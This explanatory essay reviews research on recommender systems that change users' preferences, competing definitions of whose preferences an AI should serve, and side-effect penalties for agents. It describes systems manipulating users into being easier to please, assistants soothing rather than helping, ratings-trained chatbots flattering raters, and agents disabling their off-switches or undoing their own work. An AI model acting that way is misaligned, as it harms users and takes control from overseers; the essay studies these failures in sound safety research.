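Users of the long-term recommender engaged the most, but the items they engaged with would have had slightly negative value to them under their initial preferences. The penalty largely solved this problem but reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and his co-authors call slight but most companies would consider large. A company switching from the short-term recommender to the penalised one would lose only 8% of its engagement.

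The high sums are weak evidence of success because the penalised systems were trained on that sum. The plots of users' preferences are better evidence, since they show that users of the penalised long-term system stayed closer to both safe shifts.

For these results the researchers had access to the simulated users' true preferences. In practice a company would have only the network's estimates, so they also trained recommenders on users that the network simulated. The penalty still worked, giving a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 without it. The network's estimates of these sums were 15.15 and 7.17, which is close for the penalised system but more than twice the true value for the unpenalised one. The estimates are accurate enough to choose between the two systems, but not to approve any system that scores above a fixed threshold, because a threshold of 7 would let the company release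 the harmful one.

A likely reason for the error is that the unpenalised system causes its own distribution shift. It moves users towards preferences that are rare in the logs, so the network has the least data on the users who change the most.

### Where the method is weak

Carroll and his co-authors wrote the rules for how their simulated users change, and they acknowledge choosing a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. They also gave the network the same choice rule that the users followed. In their tests, a moderately wrong rule did little harm, but a rule that was further off did more. They generated the logs from recommenders that made many random or nearly random choices, which gave the network plenty of data on how users respond to a random feed. Real logs come mostly from recommenders that tailor their choices to each user, so a company's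 estimate of the natural shift would probably be worse.

Someone also has to choose which preference shifts count as safe. A random feed reflects whatever is on the site. In the simulation the content was evenly spread, but if 80% of a site's videos were sensationalised, the random feed would be mostly sensationalised too, and the method would treat its effects as natural. The method can also penalise changes that people welcome. If a recommender introduces a man to jazz and he comes to love it, the method penalises the system for his new taste, because a random feed would rarely have shown him any jazz.

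The network can learn only from reactions to content that people have already seen, which is a serious limitation when preferences are undefined. If the woman with her mother's letters were offered generated ones, the network would still output a distribution over how much she liked them. If her preference is undefined, the penalty would measure her distance from a starting point that existed only in the network's output. Carroll and colleagues mention the related limitation that their method assumes fixed preferences exist.

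### How much do real feeds change people?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, has argued that a system maximising clicks will change people so that they become more predictable. In a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff called this claim bold and surprising and asked for evidence. The main field experiments since then have mostly measured political attitudes, so they test a related claim about changed preferences rather than Russell's claim about predictability.

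The study with the briefest exposure found the least effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. People watched for 23 minutes on average and then completed surveys, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect.

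In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. They showed some people more posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and showed others fewer. The effect was small. Northeastern University reports that people who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about two points cooler. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from such a heated period.

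*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For up to six months, a browser extension gave each person either their normal feed or one of five alternatives meant to reduce hostility or add reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points out of 100. On the main index of polarisation, the effect was tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations. The final survey took place in January 2025, so this result reflects less than five months of exposure.

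The downsides were small too. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. A company might therefore be able to change how its feed affects people without losing much engagement, which is more encouraging than the 30% loss in Carroll's simulation. The comparison is loose, though, because Stray and his co-authors wanted to change attitudes rather than preserve preferences. Under a penalty based on initial preferences, their success would have counted as a harm.

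In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, articles from the other side make people more partisan. The experiment also casts doubt on this, because adding news from ideologically diverse sources reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. The two results don't contradict each other directly, since the simulation was about clicks and the experiment was about feelings towards parties. Still, a real recommender might not make users more partisan by showing them articles from the other side.

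### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of these experiments because it tested both switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off. For about seven weeks in 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.

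Among roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president was 7.4 percentage points higher than among those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on their views.

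The accounts people followed help explain this. The algorithm showed them posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. A different field experiment, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), supports the idea that following matters. Young adults who were given incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators moved to the left in their policy views.

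The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties. Many people form those attitudes over years, whereas the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine were fairly new issues in 2023. Perhaps some participants had no settled view on them and the feed helped to create one. They may equally have had weak views that changed, and the surveys can't distinguish these possibilities.

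### Why small effects don't settle the long-term question

In an earlier study with Meta, researchers switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election and found no effect on political attitudes. The algorithms could still have influenced those attitudes. If they had already changed whom people followed, switching them off would leave much of that influence in place. Carroll's random-feed baseline could have the same problem if researchers estimated it from people who had spent years on an algorithmic feed. The network that works backwards to infer initial preferences would then have to correct for all of those years.

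Short experiments also can't show whether an effect grows. Suppose a new feed moves people two points in ten days. They may have reacted at once and then stopped, or they may be closing 5% of a 40-point gap every ten days, in which case they will have moved about 19 points after 130 days. The 1.5 points that Stray and colleagues found after several months are evidence against rapid growth, at least for their feeds. They suspect that they measured the full effect, since users usually adjust to a changed algorithm within about three months, but opinions could take much longer to change than habits of use.

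These experiments also change the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a platform changed its feed for everybody, people's friends would share different posts, and politicians and journalists would have reason to write differently. Stray and his co-authors expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects than their experiment did. Their browser extension also didn't work on phones, where people do most of their browsing.

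Finally, the alternative feeds followed rules researchers had written in advance, whereas the system in the tampering simulation searched by trial and error for the sequence of articles that produced the most reward. Small effects from a fixed rule therefore don't rule out larger effects from a system that searches, especially one that adapts its strategy to each person.

A platform could get much better evidence by giving a small random share of new accounts a chronological or random feed and surveying them for several years alongside other new users. This experiment wouldn't capture the effects of changing everyone's feed at once, but it would avoid the problem of earlier exposure on the same platform and provide the data on natural preference shifts needed for a penalty like Carroll's.

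## Whose preferences count when the system changes them: eight definitions compared

The penalty on recommenders in the last section gave equal weight to the judgements of three versions of each user. Leaving one version out, or weighting them differently, would have produced a system that recommends different things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of deciding whose judgement a system should serve when it can change the person who is judging. In the paper's model, every version of a person puts a value on everything, so preferences can change but are never undefined.

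The opening example is Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should obey her earlier or later request. The case is harder if the assistant caused the change. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

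### A reward function for each version of a person

The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them, written R_θ, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the person could be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things, including beliefs and moods. The system's actions can alter it, so the rule for what happens next becomes:

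chance of (next situation, next θ), given (situation, θ, action)

In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, any version of the person can judge any event, even one that happens while a different version is present. This matters because people can have strong views now about a future in which they have been manipulated and are happy.

If one policy is best according to every version of the person's preferences that the system could bring about, the designer can use that policy. Otherwise the situation is "normatively ambiguous". In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which turns him back into a non-believer.

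| Reward per step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Bob currently wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would want the system to always show them to him.

Most of us would side with the original Bob. But the same numbers describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while her AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired but is glad of them once she is energised. Many people would side with the energised Diana whom the system creates, although others would find the nudging paternalistic. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so anyone who wants different answers has to bring in a judgement from outside the model.

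Carroll and colleagues argue that we can't avoid choosing a definition by making θ part of the situation and keeping one reward function that depends on it, because this either lets the current self judge each moment, which is one of their eight definitions, or leaves the choice of judge open.

### One person, three periods

An invented example shows how the definitions differ. A woman lives quietly in the village where she grew up, and her assistant could coax her into life as a touring musician. As she is now she is self A, and as a musician she would be self B. Each self values the two lives as follows:

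| Value per period | Old life | New life |
|---|---|---|
| Self A | 5 | 2 |
| Self B | 1 | 9 |

The assistant can leave her as A for three periods or turn her into B after the first. Without the assistant, she would stay A.

| Definition | Who judges | Staying | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever she is in each period | 15 | 5 + 9 + 9 = 23 |
| Final reward | Whoever she is at the end | 15 | 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 |
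| Initial reward | Self A | 15 | 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 |
| Natural shifts reward | Whoever she would have been without the system | 15 | 9 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current self, if the system leaves her development alone | 15 | Forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Her current self, one period at a time | 5 in the first period | 5 in the first period |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | 15 (A) or 3 (B) | 9 (A) or 19 (B) |
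| ParetoUD | Every self, each with a veto | Allowed | Forbidden |

### Letting the current or final self judge

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to collect clicks come close to optimizing it, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. But the system can raise its score by changing users so that they are easier to please. It would turn Bob into a believer once it could plan three steps ahead.

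Adding up to 23 also means counting one of B's points as equal to one of A's, which nothing guarantees. If B used a scale half as long, she would value the two lives at 0.5 and 4.5. Changing would then score 14 by her current selves and 9.5 by her final self, so staying would win both times. Carroll and colleagues consider whether Bob could protect himself by reporting a bigger loss than −100. But the believer could reply by reporting a bigger gain, and neither would have a reason to stop.

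Final reward assumes that people judge best in hindsight. The usual way of training chat assistants on human ratings resembles it, since people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or hidden something from them. This definition gives the system even more freedom than real-time reward, because the person's earlier objections don't count. With Bob, the system can raise its score in a single step by showing him one conspiracy theory. He becomes a believer and scores that step at 100, while the original Bob would have scored doing nothing at 10.

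### Letting the first self judge

Under initial reward, later changes of mind don't count, which seems to remove any reason for the system to cause them. A company comes close to this if it learns a user's reward function once and then trains a system to maximise it. In the village example, a system using this definition keeps the woman at home.

One problem is lock-in. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the company learns his preferences, the system will keep showing them to him and will draw him back in if he loses interest. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

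Initial reward can also push people away from the values it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages him, and he becomes a poet but hates it, with a reward of −10 per step. The system keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted to write poetry. So a system can have an incentive to change someone even when their later preferences don't affect its score.

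Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by judging outcomes by the selves the person would have become without the system. Suppose the villager had an even chance of becoming B on her own after the first period. The old life would then be worth an average of 3 in each later period and the new life 5.5, so changing would score 16 and keeping the old life 11. This definition doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the system, so the system still pushes him into poetry. The natural course may also be a bad one, as with the recommender penalty.

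Constrained real-time reward, which the paper introduces, evaluates outcomes by the person's current preferences but forbids any policy that alters how the person develops. This prevents influence, but in most of the paper's examples it leaves doing nothing as the only permitted policy. It would also rule out tutors and therapists, whose job is to change people.

### How far ahead the system plans

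Myopic reward counts only the current step. In the village example, both options score 5 in the first period, so whether the system changes her depends on how it breaks ties. Earlier experiments with the prisoner's dilemma showed that training for immediate reward doesn't always produce a short-sighted system.

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long planning horizons are safer, and Carroll and colleagues explain why both sides were partly right. A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence, such as those that take ten steps to carry out. It also gives later rewards more time to outweigh an early loss. In Bob's case, showing him conspiracy theories for two steps scores −100 + 100 = 0, against 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it scores 100 against 30.

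The paper proves a general result for people who can change only once and can't change back. Under real-time reward, changing such a person is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it. The villager gains 4 a period as B, so the system would recover an initial loss of 40 in ten periods.

But a longer horizon can also reveal harm. Clickbait gets the most engagement at first but later makes users distrust the site, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

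The same kind of influence can become worthwhile as the horizon grows, then stop being worthwhile as it grows further. In one of the paper's models, influencing the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 a step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the system at 5 steps and again at 20 would miss the incentive to influence the person.

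### Picking one self, or asking them all

With privileged reward, the designer chooses one version of the person as the right judge, whether or not the person is ever in that state. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster is one example. A good choice leads to good results, but the designer has to justify it, and a system that serves the ambitious Derek will still make him miserable.

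The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the system influence people when all their possible selves would accept the result. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which a policy has if every self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every θ

The designer picks a policy that passes this test and that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Changing the villager fails the test because A would lose 6, although B would gain 16.

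Doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD, and it may be the only policy that does. ParetoUD selects it for both Bob and Diana. ParetoUD also gives a veto to every self the system could create, including those it never will. Suppose the assistant could make the village quieter, which A would like and B would hate. B could block the improvement even if the assistant never intended to turn A into B.

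ParetoUD is sometimes too cautious, but it can also allow changes that seem harmful. In one of the paper's less realistic examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and manages two. ParetoUD allows this because his calm self and his anxious selves all prefer two units to one. Yet he used to rate his days at −1 and now rates them at −5. The comparison leaves out the harm of his anxiety because each self judges both outcomes in its own frame of mind, so no self compares being calm with being anxious. Carroll and colleagues call this result hard to assess. It seems a serious flaw in a test meant to guarantee that no self is harmed, because most people would count becoming anxious as a harm.

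"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that each of the eight definitions either tends to cause unwanted influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. Its evidence is a handful of small examples with hand-picked numbers, which are enough to refute a claim that any of the definitions always works but can't be used to estimate how often each would fail with real users. Some of the verdicts also depend on the authors' own view of which influence is bad, as they acknowledge.

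The comparison assumes complete knowledge of every self's reward function and of how the selves change, which a real company wouldn't have. The conflicts remain even with this knowledge, so better methods for learning preferences wouldn't remove them. The authors are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

### When the first self has no value to give

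All of these comparisons assume that A can value a life she has never lived. Delete her 2 for the new life, and the score for changing her, judged by her first self, becomes:

5 + ? + ?

Staying has a score of 15, as before, but the score for changing is now unknown. Changing would score higher than staying if the missing value were above 5, and lower if it were below 5. A rough estimate could be enough to decide. If A were sure that the new life was worth less than 4 a period to her, changing would score less than 13 and she should stay. But if she could say only that it was worth between 0 and 8, changing could score anywhere from 5 to 21, which wouldn't settle the choice.

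The gap affects the eight definitions differently. Natural shifts reward needs the missing number too, and so does privileged reward if the designer has picked A. With ParetoUD, nobody can check whether A would veto the change, so a careful designer would have to forbid it. Real-time, final and constrained real-time reward never used A's view of the new life, so their answers stay the same. The first two still favour changing her, by 23 to 15 and 19 to 15, and the third still forbids it. So when a preference is undefined, the definitions that give a clear answer are mostly those that rule out change altogether and those that let the system create the preferences used to judge it.

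In practice, the gap might go unnoticed. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method produces, and such a method would fill the gap with a number, as it would for the generated letters. The system would leave her alone if that number were 4 and change her if it were 6.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that blanks like this are common in the biggest decisions of people's lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. Someone who has never had a child can read about parenthood and talk to parents, but on Paul's view they can't know what it will be like for them. By the time they find out, they may judge it by different preferences.

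This makes it hard to tell whether A's preference is unknown or undefined. A may have a preference about touring that only the experience could reveal, but the person who comes back from the tour is B, and B's answer doesn't show what A preferred. A's preference would be unknown rather than undefined if, for example, her values implied that she should trust the reports of villagers who became musicians. Even if it is undefined, A could still have a clear preference about whether to try the new life and find out, and an assistant could respect that preference without putting a value on the life itself.

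In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use Paul's work to argue against freezing people's preferences, since an assistant that ties someone to their present values may keep them from experiences through which people grow. They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks a rational choice should weigh the values of our past, present and future selves together. In a simple version for the villager, A and B would each judge both options, and changing would win if B's judgement had more than about 27% of the weight. Without A's value, this calculation also fails unless we give A no weight.

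### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from psychological evidence that people construct many of their preferences as they choose and act. They don't think AI systems can avoid taking part in this, and they criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. They would let a system try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but would limit how it may change the person.

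One of these limits is bounded influence. The designer compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with their expected preferences under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the system must satisfy:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

B is the total budget for influence, and δ_max is meant to limit the size of any single step. Suppose versions A and B of the villager are 1 apart and the baseline leaves her as A. Turning her into B after the first period gives distances of 0, 1 and 1, which use up 2 of the budget. Either a total budget of 1.5 or a δ_max of 0.5 would forbid the change.

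The formulas don't quite match the stated aim, which is to limit how much a person changes and how fast. In effect, δ_max limits how far the person can ever be from the baseline, rather than how fast they change. If a system moves someone by 0.1 a step, they are 0.6 from the baseline after six steps, which exceeds a δ_max of 0.5 even though every step was small. The sum counts a lasting change again in every period. A new taste of size 0.1 uses 1 unit of budget over 10 periods and 10 units over 100, so even a small permanent change could exceed the budget over a lifetime.

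Another weakness is that the test compares only averages. If preferences are points on a line and a system randomly pushes people one unit to the left or right, the expected preference doesn't move and Δ is zero, so a system that polarised everyone could pass. Comparing whole distributions would fix this. A designer could also limit how fast preferences change by capping the change at each step.

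Bounded influence does protect against a danger in another of the proposal's rules, reflective endorsement, under which the person's final self shouldn't regret what happened. B values her new history at 19 and the old life at 3, so she has no regrets, and this rule alone would let the assistant create her. Kanwal and Tran also require that a system shouldn't increase conflict between someone's immediate wants and deeper commitments beyond a limit, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. They don't specify the limits, the measure of distance or the baseline, and they acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline suits some people badly, such as those with an addiction.

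Bounded influence needs a distance between A and B, and it may not have one when A has no value for the new life. With the original numbers, we could measure the distance by adding the changes in her two values, 4 for the old life and 7 for the new one, to get 11. Without A's value for the new life, we have 4 plus an unknown amount, and it isn't clear that forming a first opinion about something is a change of any particular size.

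Their last rule, empowerment under uncertainty, comes closer. When the system's estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable, it should favour keeping that person's options open. If the villager could become a musician later but couldn't go back, this probably means leaving her as A for now. This is sensible whether her preference is unknown or undefined. But if it is undefined, waiting may never produce a better estimate, and a system that waits for one will have chosen the old life for her. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this rule, and they assume throughout that there is a true level of well-being to estimate.

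### Assistants that hold people to their old values

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, study the opposite danger, in which an assistant keeps people as they were while the world around them changes. In their model a person's values are a point V in a space with many dimensions. The point E marks the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions, and the assistant keeps a running estimate M of what the person values. In the simplest version, the values and the estimate change at these rates:

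rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The person learns from their surroundings at rate w, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. The number α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate. The authors call this "alignment strength", although they accept that it is really a kind of influence. Because M is built from the person's past, the pull is always backwards. If conditions drift at a steady speed, the person ends up behind them by:

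lag = speed × (α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a speed of 0.002), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's pull. In this model, a stronger pull always increases the lag, and faster updating reduces it.

A sudden change in conditions can do more damage. In a simulation of an extreme change, people with a weak pull from their assistants recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull stayed badly adapted. This second group also kept using their assistants, because in the model people trust an assistant that agrees with them.

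The paper suggests weakening the pull whenever a person is far from E. The assistant would then have to know which values suit the times, which brings back the problem of choosing a privileged judge. The model also counts any distance from E as a loss, so it was bound to show that holding people back is harmful. If society were drifting towards cruelty, a person who lagged behind would be better for it. The paper says that it makes no ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral duty, but the model can't represent fulfilling that duty as a benefit.

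It also cannot represent a missing value, because everyone in the simulations has a position on all 60 dimensions from the start. If touring were one of them, the villager would need a number for it, and the natural choice would be 0, the middle of the scale. That would record her as indifferent to touring when she has no view of it yet. The assistant would copy the 0 into its estimate and pull her back towards the middle as she began to form a view.

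## Side-effect penalties: keeping the world close to a baseline

Most of the definitions that Carroll and colleagues compared require knowing how some version of a person values each outcome. Other researchers try to avoid modelling people's values by limiting how much an agent changes the world beyond what its task requires.

The standard example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in its path. If its designers reward only speed, it will walk into the vase. The designers would have preferred the vase intact, but they never told the robot, so this is an unknown preference. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else that the robot shouldn't break. Nor can they forbid all irreversible changes, because a robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty that they could subtract from the reward for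 the task:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance of the world from a baseline)

With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for making an omelette.

### What the agent can no longer do

An early idea was to penalise an agent for any change it couldn't reverse. In one test puzzle, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will stay stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. Both routes therefore get the same penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one, which leaves the box stuck in the corner.

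Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed counting how many situations the agent puts out of reach. Their measure, relative reachability, is:

penalty = the average over all situations s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) is how easily the agent could get from x to s. It is 0 if the agent can't get there, and otherwise γⁿ, where n is the number of steps and γ is 1 or slightly less. Suppose the puzzle has ten possible situations, all within reach at the start, and γ is 1. If pushing the box aside makes two of them unreachable and pushing it into the corner makes six unreachable, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.6. This difference gives the agent a reason to take the longer route, and it did so in the experiments.

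Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced situations with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could collect for that goal if it took action a in situation s and then did its best. Its reward for each action is:

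R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing))

R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. With three invented auxiliary goals, the penalty for stepping into the vase might look like this:

| Auxiliary goal | Q if the robot does nothing | Q if it steps into the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Sweep the floor | 6 | 5 | 1 |
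| Reach the charger | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The changes add up to 10 and the middle column to 20, so the ratio is 0.5. Turner and his co-authors used a default λ of 0.67, which makes the penalty about 0.34. If this step gets a task reward of 1, its total is 0.66. Suppose a step around the vase gets a task reward of only 0.9 but changes the three abilities by a total of 1. Its penalty is 0.03 and its total is 0.87, so the robot goes around the vase.

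The robot is also penalized for getting closer to the charger, although that seems harmless. Turner and colleagues penalize increases in ability because an agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost every goal better than one that is about to shut down. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch.

The auxiliary goals were generated at random, and five were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. The paper suggests this worked because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to be correlated, so an action that ruins one goal usually ruins many others, including the one the designers forgot to specify.

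### Three baselines

As with distribution shift, the result depends on the baseline the world is compared with. Krakovna and her co-authors tested three baselines in small grid environments, two of which contain a conveyor belt.

In the sushi environment, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. The agent's task is to reach a square elsewhere, which it can do without touching the dish. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the dish is still there, the agent is penalized once the customer eats the sushi, so it takes the dish off the belt. This is interference, which means stopping something that the agent didn't cause and doesn't need to stop to complete its task. The penalty caused the interference here, since an agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

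The inaction baseline fixes this by comparing the world with what it would be like if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent receives no penalty.

But this baseline fails in the vase environment, where a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break unless the agent removes it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for the rescue. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent then receives a small penalty for every step that the vase stays intact. If the penalty were 1 a step and 15 steps remained, the penalties would total 15. The agent can avoid most of them by putting the vase back on the belt, and it did. Krakovna and her co-authors call this offsetting, because the agent undoes its own work to return to the baseline.

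Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares the world with what would have happened if it had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has nothing to offset.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's sushi | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
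| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Rescues the vase |

These results are for relative reachability with γ below 1. When γ equals 1, the inaction baseline passes both tests, because the agent can put the vase back at any time and so receives no penalty for removing it.

The stepwise baseline can underpenalize delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and one auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. With γ at 0.99, disabling the switch now is worth 100 for that goal. Doing nothing now is worth 99, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty before scaling is only 1. If the agent instead looks ahead to what happens when it keeps doing nothing, it predicts that it will be shut down, and the penalty rises to 100. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, the agent without this look-ahead disabled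 the switch, while the version with it was the only agent to pass all five tests.

Looking ahead isn't always enough, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the expected damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Its later actions are compared with doing nothing, which now leads to a broken vase, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. A simpler problem arises on a winding road, where a car crashes if its driver does nothing for a moment. An agent that compares its driving with doing nothing therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

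Krakovna once thought the stepwise baseline was clearly the best, but the door example changed her mind. On AXRP, she told Filan that some offsetting is good, such as closing the door or cleaning up pollution from a power plant the agent built. She now leans towards the inaction baseline and blames the bad offsetting on the task reward, which rewarded the agent for rescuing the vase but not for keeping it safe. Filan doubted that designers could fix this in general. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, people will live longer and do countless things they otherwise wouldn't have, and nobody can list all those effects in the task. Krakovna had no good answer to that. She also pointed out that a world in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent runs.

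### Keeping future tasks possible

The door example comes from Krakovna and her co-authors, who try to explain why side effects matter. They suggest that people may later want the agent to do some other, still unknown task in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it for a dinner party. They therefore reward the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks.

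On its own, this reward again encourages interference, because a customer who eats the sushi rules out every future task that involves sushi. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, it could do better than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The proposed solution is to imagine a second agent that followed the baseline policy and now attempts the same future task. The real agent gets credit only for tasks that the second agent could also complete, and no sooner than the second agent would complete them.

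The trained agent took the sushi in every episode without the second agent and in none with it. When a small neural network replaced the exact calculations, the agent took the sushi in 64% of episodes without the second agent and 5% with it. In the hardest box puzzle, the network version caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method prevents interference only in deterministic environments. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of walking in. The agent should leave the sushi for the customer if they come, and shouldn't destroy it if they don't. Averaging over both futures produces neither behavior, and Krakovna said she hadn't found a satisfying alternative.

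### SafeLife

All of these environments are tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, offered a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns reward for tasks such as building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which do not affect the reward. The first agents trained there did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

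Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. Calculating abilities for many random goals would have taken far too long, so they used a single goal. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress the screen into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent practised this goal for a million steps and then spent 3.9 million on its real task with the penalty. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed if left alone. For each task, they compared the results with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty:

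| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Surprisingly, a penalty raised the reward in two tasks. The researchers suspect it also happened to guide learning. They couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, when more goals had helped in the small environments. Results also varied a lot between sets of levels. Increasing the weight of the penalty made the agent more cautious, and eventually it stopped moving.

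A cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects in some tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, this penalty usually made the agent wander about without earning any reward.

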